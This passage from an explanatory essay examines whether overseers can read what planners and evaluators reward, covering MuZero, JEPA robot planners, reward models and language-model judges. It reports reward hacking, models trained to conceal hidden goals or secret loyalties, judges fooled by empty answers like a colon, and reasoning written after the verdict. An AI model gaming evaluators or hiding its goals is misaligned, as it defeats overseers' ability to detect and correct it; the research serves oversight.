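Guei and colleagues decoded part of a Gomoku search tree and compared each decoded board with the real one. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions, but blurred where one branch placed a stone on an occupied point and where another had White complete five in a row after Black had already won. Such nodes became more common near the end of a game and in larger searches.

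White's illegal five in a row hardly affected the value, which still predicted a win for Black. To test this more widely, the researchers unrolled the model for 100 moves past the end of each of 500 games. The values stayed accurate for about ten moves. The blur could therefore be a useful warning that the model has moved beyond familiar positions, but an overseer can't use it to tell whether the value is wrong.

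MuZero also averages many values, which reduces the error when some are too high and others too low. It helps less when most are wrong in the same direction. Guei and colleagues measured the errors by comparing the values of unrolled states with the values that the same network gave to encodings of the real positions. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors than single values. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, apparently because most of the errors were in the same direction.

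The researchers conclude that planning can correct the mistakes of the dynamics function. But their comparison can't detect a mistake that the network also makes about real positions. If the network overrates a certain kind of Go position, it will overrate both the encoded and the unrolled versions, and the difference between them could be zero. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee that the network rewards the right things.

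It also doesn't always protect the program's play, which got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once searches ran to thousands of simulations. The decline was smaller in DeepMind's larger version. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that its average score on Atari games stopped improving at around 100 simulations and fell only slightly after that. In Go, it matched a search that used the game's exact rules, even with 100 times as much search time as in training.

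### What can be recovered and what the planner uses

The clear boards decoded in Go and Gomoku show that MuZero's latent states can contain a readable picture of the game. Ordinary MuZero's states may not contain one, because the decoder's loss also trained the rest of the network to keep information the decoder used. To find out what ordinary MuZero retains, researchers would have to train it without a decoder, freeze it, and then fit a decoder to its latent states.

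Picture quality also had little to do with how well the program played. Guei and colleagues varied the weight λ₁ on the picture error. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at weights up to 15 and much better at 25 and above. But with the mismatch term switched on, the program scored 384 points at a weight of 1 and 359 at a weight of 25, and its scores showed no clear trend across the settings they tried.

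A decoder can fail to show information that the model has. The decoded Breakout pictures are missing the ball, although a program that scores more than 350 points presumably has some information about where it is. The ball covers only a few of the 9,216 pixels in each picture, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's loss. The blurred Gomoku boards are further evidence, because the value function could still identify the winner when the picture was no longer clear.

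A decoder, like a probe, can reveal information that the value function doesn't use. An overseer who sees an intact vase in the picture can't conclude that the robot will try not to break it.

### Planning towards a picture

Planners like V-JEPA 2 have no value network, so they offer a simpler test. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes one that controls a robot arm. JEPA is co-author LeCun's name for models that predict learned representations instead of pixels. The team trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video and froze it. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, without rewards or task labels.

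As with LeWorldModel, the user sets a task with a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns it into 256 patches of 1,408 numbers each, and the planner looks for the action that minimizes

cost = sum of |predicted number − goal number|

over all 360,448 pairs. It tries 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, which takes about 16 seconds. The robot makes one movement of at most about 13 cm, takes a new picture and plans again.

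In two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, the arm reached the target position in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these longer tasks, Assran and colleagues supplied three photographs in order: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. People therefore supplied the outline of the plan, and anyone could read it. Assran and colleagues say that planning without intermediate photographs remains difficult.

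They also plotted the objective that the planner minimizes for every movement the arm could make in a horizontal plane. The plot was a smooth bowl whose lowest point was in the right direction but at about half the correct distance, so the planner would tend to move the arm too little and then correct this with the next movement. This is a good use of a queryable objective because one plot shows how the planner ranks a whole range of actions, but it covers only one scene and one goal.

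The formula and the photograph are both readable, but how near a scene is to the photograph still depends on the encoder. Suppose the photograph shows a cup on a shelf with the curtains open, and the user cares only about the cup. If the cup is now off the shelf and the curtains are closed, the planner might move the cup to the shelf, or it might only open the curtains. Nobody can tell from the formula which of the resulting scenes is nearer to the photograph.

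### When the wrong scene is nearer

In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) measured how well distance in the latent space matches distance in the task. For each pair of images, they compared the squared distance between the latent states with the squared difference in what matters for the task, such as an object's position and angle. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both distances put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

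For LeWorldModel, the correlation was 0.13 on a task of pushing a block into place and 0.00 on a task of moving a cube. For DINO-WM, a similar planner with a ready-made image encoder, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.46. But probes could accurately recover most of the relevant information from both planners. LeWorldModel's encoder recorded the block's position, but the planner's cost function barely depended on it.

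For example, suppose a latent state has two numbers: the brightness of the room, and the cup's position in metres divided by 10. One plan puts the cup in the right place but leaves the brightness off by 0.5, so its squared distance from the goal is 0.5² = 0.25. Another gets the brightness right but leaves the cup two metres away, so its squared distance is 0.2² = 0.04. The planner chooses the second plan because its distance is smaller. A probe would still recover the cup's exact position by multiplying the second number by 10.

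Hu and colleagues prove that the gap can be as wide as one likes. In their example, a latent state has n numbers, of which k record the task's state on a scale shrunk by a factor α. The rest vary independently of the task. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared task distance is then

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (n − k) / (α⁴k))

With 192 latent numbers, as in LeWorldModel, two of them for the task, and α = 0.1, the correlation is about 0.001, although a linear probe would still be exact. So a successful probe of this kind of planner gives an overseer almost no information about what the cost function rewards.

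The researchers also tested this by training one version of the encoder to make latent distances match task distances, and another to make the task's state easy to decode. The distance-trained version beat LeWorldModel on all five tasks. On Two-Room, where an agent has to go through a door to reach some of its goals, it raised success from 82.5% to 92.7%, while the easily decoded version reached only 83.3%. The block-pushing task was an exception, with the easily decoded version slightly ahead of the distance-trained one. DINO-WM did worst on that task despite its better distances, probably because it predicted future states less accurately.

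*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* describes how a bad distance measure misleads a planner in the same two-room environment. LeWorldModel's latent distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units, flattened out, and began to fall beyond about 120. From that far away, the planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. In 26 of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, it finished further from the goal than it had started. Two 2026 papers report similar problems. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* found low-cost regions far from the goal where the planner got stuck. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* found that distances computed with DINOv2, the encoder in DINO-WM, did not track progress towards a target.

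In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a probe decoded the agent's position with an r² of 0.99. Replacing the latent distance with the distance between decoded positions raised success on distant goals from 13 of 50 to 44 of 50, with no retraining. This objective is also much easier for a person to read, because it is just straight-line distance and does not account for the wall. A learned estimate of travel time did account for the wall and reached 49 of 50 goals, but with another copy of the planner it reached only 17, compared with 35 using decoded positions. The results come from one simple environment, where two coordinates are enough to describe a goal.

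Other repairs make the cost function harder to read. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) aligns latent distances with a value function. The cost is still a distance, but it now approximates a learned value, so it is hard to read for the same reasons as MuZero's value function.

### Editing a plan to see what matters

Researchers could test whether a decoded picture shows what MuZero uses by editing the latent state behind it. They would need a frozen Go program and a decoder trained afterwards on its unrolled latent states. They would change a latent state until one stone disappeared from the decoded board, then check whether the predicted value changed as much as it does when they remove that stone from a real board. They could also search for pairs of latent states that decode to the same picture but have very different values. If the value changes matched and such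 pairs were rare, an overseer could reasonably trust the pictures.

For a planner whose goal is given as a photograph, researchers could change the scene itself. They could move the cup by 5 cm, close the curtains, or put someone's hand under the cup, and record how much each change adds to the learned distance from the goal. Other people could then use the list of these amounts to predict which of two outcomes the planner will score as closer to the goal in rooms it has never seen. If they were usually right, the learned distance would be readable for that kind of task. If the amount added by closing the curtains varied widely from room to room, no short list would describe the learned distance.

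The vase needs a separate test because the latent state may not represent it at all. Researchers could train MuZero in a house where breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward, freeze the network, and try to recover the vase's state from the future latent states it predicts. If they couldn't, an overseer would need to run the robot's planned actions through a second model trained to predict everything the camera records.

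## Whether the scores in language-model search can be read

When a search works on text, anyone can read the options without a decoder, because each node in the tree is a sentence or paragraph. Text search should therefore be the best case for the view that external search makes a system's goal inspectable. But the scores used to choose between the options usually come from a network, and a person can understand two sentences without knowing why one scored higher.

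### How a search wrapper works

A search wrapper is an ordinary program that calls a language model many times to answer one question. It uses an evaluator's scores to decide which of the model's suggested steps to extend, which to drop and when to stop.

Two systems from 2023 established the basic design that later ones followed. In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues used the same language model to write candidate steps and to judge how promising they were, so the program could look ahead and backtrack. In Reasoning via Planning, Hao and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search and also had the language model predict the situation each action would lead to. Many later systems score with a separate reward model or with a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct.

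Suppose someone asks an assistant what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night. No written check can determine which advice is best, so the program uses a reward model to score the answers. The program gets two opening steps and two continuations of each, then returns the finished answer with the highest score.

| Branch | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Talk to your neighbour first, because they may not know about the barking. | 1.10 |
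| A1 | If that doesn't help, contact the council. | 1.39 |
| A2 | Offer to walk the dog in the evening, as it may be bored. | 1.21 |
| B | Keep a diary of the barking for a week. | 0.90 |
| B1 | Then show it to your neighbour and look for a solution together. | 1.42 |
| B2 | Then send it to the council. | 0.75 |

The program returns B followed by B1, which beat A1 by 0.03. The tree doesn't show why. The reward model may give higher scores to evidence, to cooperation or just to the word "together". An engineer can delete "together" and rescore the text, and if B1's score falls to 1.35, that word decided the answer. But the engineer would need more queries to learn whether the word also affects scores for advice about a lease or chest pain.

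### What each kind of evaluator shows

An outcome reward model scores a finished answer. Engineers typically build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains. They train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

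P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. If the scores in the dog example are on this scale, a lead of 1 point would mean a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 0.03 would mean about 51%. The reward model rated the two answers as nearly equal, and the search still chose one.

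The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score means little by itself. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten open reward models, given the same question, had average scores ranging from −30.4 to 16.6.

A process reward model scores each step, which helps an engineer see where a solution went wrong. Suppose the three steps of one solution score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.31, and those of another score 0.6 each. The program needs a rule for combining each solution's scores. If it multiplies them, the first solution wins by 0.27 to 0.22. If it takes the lowest score, the second wins by 0.6 to 0.31. Anyone can read this rule in the code, and it can change the answer, but it doesn't explain why the first solution's third step scored 0.31.

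Developers can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge. The instructions are in plain English, so an overseer can see what the developers asked for, but how the model applies a word like "helpful" depends on its weights.

Even getting a number out of a judge can be difficult. One method that takes little compute is to look at the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three judges from the Qwen3 family didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs of answers. For 924 such pairs, the researchers took a verdict from the first token, then swapped the order of the answers. The verdict flipped in 89.7% of cases, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish writing. The method changed the judges' measured accuracy by less than one point in seven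 of ten conditions, so someone who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the problem.

The most informative kind of judge writes its reasons before it gives a score. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses one to screen conversations, though not as part of a search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of its reasoning model R1, describes a keyword list that flags risky conversations and a second language model that then checks them against 11 written safety standards. The second model must analyse the reply before giving the number of any standard the reply breaks. On DeepSeek's own tests, this screening cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, while refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%.

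| Evaluator | What an overseer can read | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | The answer and one score | Which features of the answer produced the score |
| Process reward model | A score for each step and the rule that combines them | Why a particular step scored well or badly |
| Prompted judge | The instructions and the verdict | How the model applies the instructions |
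| Judge that writes reasons first | The instructions, the reasons and the verdict | Whether the reasons produced the verdict |

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

DeepSeek tried process rewards and tree search while developing R1 but used neither in the final system. *DeepSeek-R1* describes three problems with process reward models. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Its correctness is also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, training a language model against a learned reward led to reward hacking, where the model learns to write text that scores well without being good.

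For tree search, the team had the language model divide its answers into steps and used a trained value model to guide the search. A chess position offers a few dozen moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so the team limited how many continuations each node could have. The search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also had difficulty training a value model that could judge small steps, so they couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's cycle, in which search improves the network and the network improves the search.

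DeepSeek had difficulty using these methods for large-scale training, but it says that a process reward model is good at ranking finished answers and that tree search can improve answers when it has a value model that is already trained.

The company instead trained R1-Zero, an early version of the model, with written rules that checked the final answer and its format. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers sampled several answers and took the most common one, the score reached 86.7% without any evaluator.

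R1-Zero also learned to try alternatives and correct itself within a single long answer. This is a kind of search, but ordinary code doesn't run it, and there may be no separate component that scores the alternatives. An overseer can read the text but no longer knows where the scores are. Knowing this is the only advantage that both sides of the debate agree external search provides.

It is hard to tell how many current systems still use external search, because the companies behind the leading commercial models disclose little about the software that runs around them. Researchers still build such systems. VisInteract, the chart-making program from 2026, searches while it works on a user's request. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training, on problems whose answers a program can check. It chooses the next node to extend from anywhere in the tree, instead of working down from the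 root. The model scored 0.86 points higher on average when it learned from the wrong solution it had written most confidently than when it learned from a wrong solution chosen at random.

R1 still needed learned evaluators for general questions, where no rule can check the answer. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its language models had compared. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. People can read the guidelines, but the safety model learned from the labels. So whether anyone can read a reward model matters even for systems that don't search.

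### Whether the written reasons determine the verdict

A language model writes its text in order, so its reasons can influence its verdict only if they come before it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when a language-model judge writes its reasons first, that prose already commits to a verdict, and the final verdict merely copies it.

Writing out reasons does seem to affect most judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether judges are consistent, for example whether the answer that gets the higher score when each is scored separately also wins a direct comparison. Most judges became less consistent when told to give only a verdict. On hard comparisons, though, a few of the strongest models stayed stable or improved slightly.

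A model's answer may be largely settled before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) fitted probes to language models' activations just before their written reasoning began, and could decode the final answer. When the researchers shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the model often changed its answer and wrote reasoning to match. Some of this reasoning relied on false claims, and some reached a conclusion that didn't follow. The models were answering ordinary questions rather than acting as judges, but a judge that compares two texts could work the same way.

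In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models as judges of summaries. In most of the experiments, the two summaries being compared were paraphrases of each other written by the same language model, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older method, then swapped the labels. A judge that relies on the text should ignore the labels.

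When the researchers first showed the wrong labels and then revealed the right ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped. In a separate test, judges given these criteria were more likely than judges without them to favour a summary that the researchers had padded with repetition. The criteria gave them more ways to justify that choice, since padding can be mistaken for completeness.

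A stricter procedure worked better. It required the judge to write notes quoting the texts, then assign scores using only those notes. Verdicts changed in 5% to 22% of cases after the labels were corrected. Some of this improvement comes from ties, which these judges declared for 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs. A tie is the right answer for paraphrases, but these results don't show how the procedure would perform when one summary is clearly better.

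Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is doubtful because, by their formula, any distance above 0.5 means the two explanations point in opposite directions in the space used to compare them, which is odd for two defences of the same choice. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, so the changes in verdicts are the more convincing evidence.

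A reward model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to compare the reasons given by two reward models with reference judgements. RRM-32B paired a correct choice with unsound reasons at rates of 59.0%, 36.7% and 62.4% on three benchmarks, and Qwen3-14B did so at rates of 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%. Gemini is itself a language-model judge, so these figures are only as reliable as its assessments.

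Developers can train for better reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes multiplying a reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons:

total reward = reward for reasons × reward for verdict

The first factor is higher when the judge lists the reasons people gave, and lists them early. If people gave two reasons and the judge lists three, the factor is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83 when the judge's first and third reasons match, and (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 when its second and third match. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) don't need human reasons. They sample several judgements with the same correct verdict and train the model to prefer the better-argued ones.

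Both methods should produce reasons that people find more convincing, which is useful if those reasons determine the verdict. If they don't, the training could make a misleading explanation harder to spot, as with the deceptive SameGame explanation that people rated above the real statistics.

Looking inside a judge to see what its verdict depends on hasn't resolved the question either. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) establishes that a judge's activations contain a signal about which answer is better and that changing the activations changes the verdict, but not that the judge used the signal to reach its verdict. Across 39 cases, how early in the network an intervention could flip the verdict was almost unrelated to how much a probe improved on the judge's own verdicts (a correlation of 0.06).

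### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model that returns only a number gives engineers no reasoning to check, but they can query it as often as they like. Christian and colleagues had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

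The complete rankings revealed preferences that nobody would have chosen. One developer's Gemma-based model ranked forms of "love" near the top, while the same developer's Llama-based model ranked three forms of "freedom" highest. The Llama-based model also ranked "homosexuals" second from last, below almost every fragment of computer code. The researchers suspect that the model learned to give words for minority groups low scores because those words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

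The models also tended to give common words higher scores. All ten did so when the question asked for the "best" thing, and seven did when it asked for the "worst". The effect shrank once the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. A few answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well as both the best and the worst thing.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models from which the reward models were built. They used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with either agency (such as "success") or communion (such as "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of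 about 0.4). The original language models showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models. It also appeared when the researchers trained reward models on identical preference data, and was slow to disappear with more data.

So an overseer who read every example in the preference data could still miss part of what the evaluator rewards. In the dog example, the 0.03 points might have come from the choice of base model, if that choice raised the score of a word like "together".

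This is some of the best evidence that people can learn something general about a learned evaluator, because the pattern held across models and questions. But the evidence is limited to very short answers. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers and more than 10¹⁰⁰ answers of 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues had to use an optimization method that looks for high and low scores without trying every answer, so it can miss some of the highest and lowest.

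### Breaking a score into parts

Another approach is to divide the score into named parts. A multi-attribute reward model scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately, then combines the scores. If an answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for truthfulness, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, its total is 0.5. An overseer can see that the low truthfulness score brought the total down. But a network still produces the 0.4. The label "truthfulness" describes what raters were asked to judge, and the network could have learned to score something else, such as a confident tone.

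ArmoRM, one of the ten models in the token study, is of this type. A small network weights its attribute scores differently for different prompts, so an overseer would have to understand that network as well as the scores.

Researchers can look for the parts without a list of attributes by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. They hope that each feature stands for a single idea, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

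*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so the score comes from a small number of active features. This is better than adding an explanation afterwards, because the features produce the score. If "apology" contributes +0.6 and "unsupported claim" −0.9, an engineer can see why an answer scored −0.3. The labels may still be wrong, since a feature labelled "apology" might also respond to sarcasm.

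*SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features for a benchmark of truthful answers and connects four of them directly with judging whether a statement is correct. One of the four is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another of the ten is labeled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". This feature could help identify false statements, but it might also penalize a true answer that contains a joke.

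*SAFER* (2025) tests whether such features matter by identifying safety-related features in a trained reward model and using them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean up. Interventions like this provide better evidence than labels because they show whether a feature can guide changes to the reward model's training. They don't provide a complete list of what the model rewards.

### Searching for a hidden goal

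Anthropic researchers have tested whether auditors can discover an objective they don't already know. They trained a language model to have a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of people to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how they gave AI agents the same challenge in 2025. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

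A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often became fixed on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. In one case, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic cautions that it also used this challenge to develop the agents, so the figures may be too favourable.

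*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little.

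The two studies differ on how much interpretability helps, perhaps partly because none of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data. The results also depended heavily on how a model acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations.

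These results carry over only partly to evaluators. A reward model also learns from examples, which suggests that its preferences may be hard to find. It can't answer questions about itself, so the most successful chat tools wouldn't work on it. But its developers usually haven't trained it to hide its preferences, they have the preference data, and an auditor can get an exact score for any text. The studies show that auditors can sometimes recover a learned objective, but that a failed search is weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

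### Planting a preference in a reward model

Researchers could adapt this kind of audit to search. They could train several dozen reward models on the same data and give each one a known preference that appears only under certain conditions. One model might add a point to advice that involves spending money, but only when the user has mentioned a debt. In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They trained a Gemma model to favour ten words related to authority, then checked which of their measures could recover those words.

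As in the volunteer test for chess logs, one group of auditors would have only the search logs, a second could also query the reward model, and a third could also examine the model's internal features. If the third group usually found the preference and the second didn't, examining the features would be worth the effort. If no group could find it, an overseer shouldn't rely on these methods to rule out a dangerous preference in a real evaluator.

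Judges that write reasons need different tests. If a judge's written reason for a low score is that the answer cites a source that doesn't exist, researchers could replace the source with a real one and see whether the score rises by a suitable amount. They could then change something absent from the reasons, such as the order of the answers or a label, and check that the score stays the same. If a judge passed both tests on thousands of unfamiliar answers, an overseer could use its reasons to predict its scores, at least for that kind of task.

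## What stronger search does to an evaluator's errors

An evaluator that scores thousands of ordinary answers correctly can still be wrong about the answer a search returns. The search returns the highest-scoring answer, which may have scored highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose an interviewer scores ten equally good job candidates, and each score is off by a random amount. The candidate with the most favorable error ranks first. With a hundred candidates, that error would usually be larger.

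If every option is truly worth 0 and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the highest score among 10 options will average about 1.5s. Among 100 options it will average about 2.5s, and among 1,000 about 3.2s. Picking the top score creates this bias, even though the evaluator's errors average zero over all the options. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in business experiments, credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing it as the optimizer's curse.

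Real options differ in quality, so searching among them usually helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much when true values and errors are both normal and independent:

expected true gain = gain in score × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is really about 1.5 points better than average. The search therefore gains about half as much as the scores indicate, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

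That reassuring result can fail when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a program correctly scores a familiar move at 1. It also scores strange moves that are truly worth 0, with errors of typical size 1. A single strange move outscores the familiar one about 16% of the time. With 100 strange moves, at least one almost certainly will, so considering more moves makes the program more likely to choose a move worth 0 over a move worth 1.

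*Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that always taking the highest score can be arbitrarily many times worse than the best possible rule, even when the errors are unbiased. It proposes a better rule, which subtracts an amount from each score based on how noisy it is. This requires knowing which scores are noisy, but a network's output may not show when an input is unlike its training data.

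Rare errors also matter more when search is stronger. Suppose an evaluator greatly overrates one answer in every 1,000. A search over 10 answers has about a 1% chance of including one, and a search over 1,000 has about a 63% chance. An engineer who checked random answers would still find the evaluator right about 99.9% of the time.

### Averages and deeper trees

Monte Carlo tree search gives some protection against evaluator errors because it averages leaf scores. If each move's score is the average of 100 leaves with independent errors of size s, the error in the average is s/10. The highest-scoring of ten equally good moves is then overrated by about 0.15s instead of 1.5s.

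Averaging protects less against evaluator errors in practice, because the selection rule sends more simulations to positions that score well, including overrated ones. Averaging also can't remove an error that the leaves share, as MuZero's results in Pong suggested. Larger trees don't guarantee better play, since MuZero played worse with them in two other video games.

Researchers had found a similar effect in older game programs, which assume that each side always picks its best move. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes work from the 1980s on artificial games in which searching deeper led to worse moves. In 2010, Nau and colleagues found that the effect was strongest when positions offered many moves, neighbouring positions had unrelated values, and the evaluator used only a few distinct scores.

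The effect is uncommon in real games, although it occurs in some parts of chess. Chess positions one move apart usually have similar prospects, so searching deeper gives better information about those prospects. Mathematical reasoning may be more susceptible, since a step can have a huge number of continuations and one mistake can make a promising proof worthless.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how true quality changes as a program selects more strongly on a learned score. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large model would score higher, mostly from 90,000 comparisons.

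In the simplest experiment, a language model wrote n answers to a prompt and the program kept the one that the small model scored highest. This is called best-of-n. The gold reward of the chosen answers rose at first and later fell, following the curve

gold reward = d(a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how quickly selection helps at first, and b sets how quickly the evaluator's errors offset the benefit. The peak is at d = a/(2b).

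With a = 1 and b = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5:

| Answers compared (n) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and the later decline is gentle. Someone watching only the small model's scores would see them keep rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Independent normal errors would have reduced the gains in gold reward without reversing them, so the fall in gold reward implies that the errors were not of that kind. But the gold reward came from another network, so the experiment measures disagreement between two models, and people might have disagreed with both.

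In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study where true reward peaks. They prove that, for best-of-n and several related methods, true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. One of their remedies is to pick an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, so that the program relies less on the top score. To tune the odds, engineers need some answers whose true reward they already know.

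Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of selection to the amount of training data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. If the data are the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and so raises the gain by only about 41%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support adds no benefit and risks over-optimization. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

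An evaluator can therefore be good enough for a search over 100 answers and unsafe, with the same weights, for a search over 100,000. Better selection rules can help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and proposes a more pessimistic way to use a single one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a variant of best-of-n that provably avoids reward hacking when success means winning pairwise comparisons. Engineers can use these methods to limit the damage from an evaluator's errors without learning what the errors are.

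### Searches that discard the right answer

Best-of-n uses the evaluator once, after the solutions are complete, while a search that scores unfinished solutions uses it at every step. An evaluator error can therefore make the search discard a partial solution that would have led to a correct answer.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step and drops the rest. In one setting, the program generated 64 partial solutions and a verifier chose 8 to continue. If five of the 64 could have led to the right answer but the verifier ranked all five below eighth, later search would not recover them.

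The researchers compared this with writing many complete solutions independently. On a set of school mathematics problems, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution. At 16 solutions it was behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder problems, search guided by a value model fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The gap was wider on the hardest problems, and widest when the verifier hadn't trained on problems of that difficulty.

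To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed discarded partial solutions several times to see whether any could reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures of value-model-guided search, the program had generated one or more workable partial solutions at some step, but the verifier had rejected them all.

The comparison somewhat favors independent sampling. It counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, but a user without an answer sheet would still have to pick the right one. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that these verifiers discarded correct work, but weaker evidence about which method would give a user better answers.

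### Judges that accept a colon

Some evaluator errors occur on inputs so strange that a normal accuracy test would never include them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one discovered when a training run collapsed. A language model was being rewarded by a judge that compared its answers with a reference solution. The model began to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

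The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space and a colon. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them, both on average across all ten responses and five sets of questions and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
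| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

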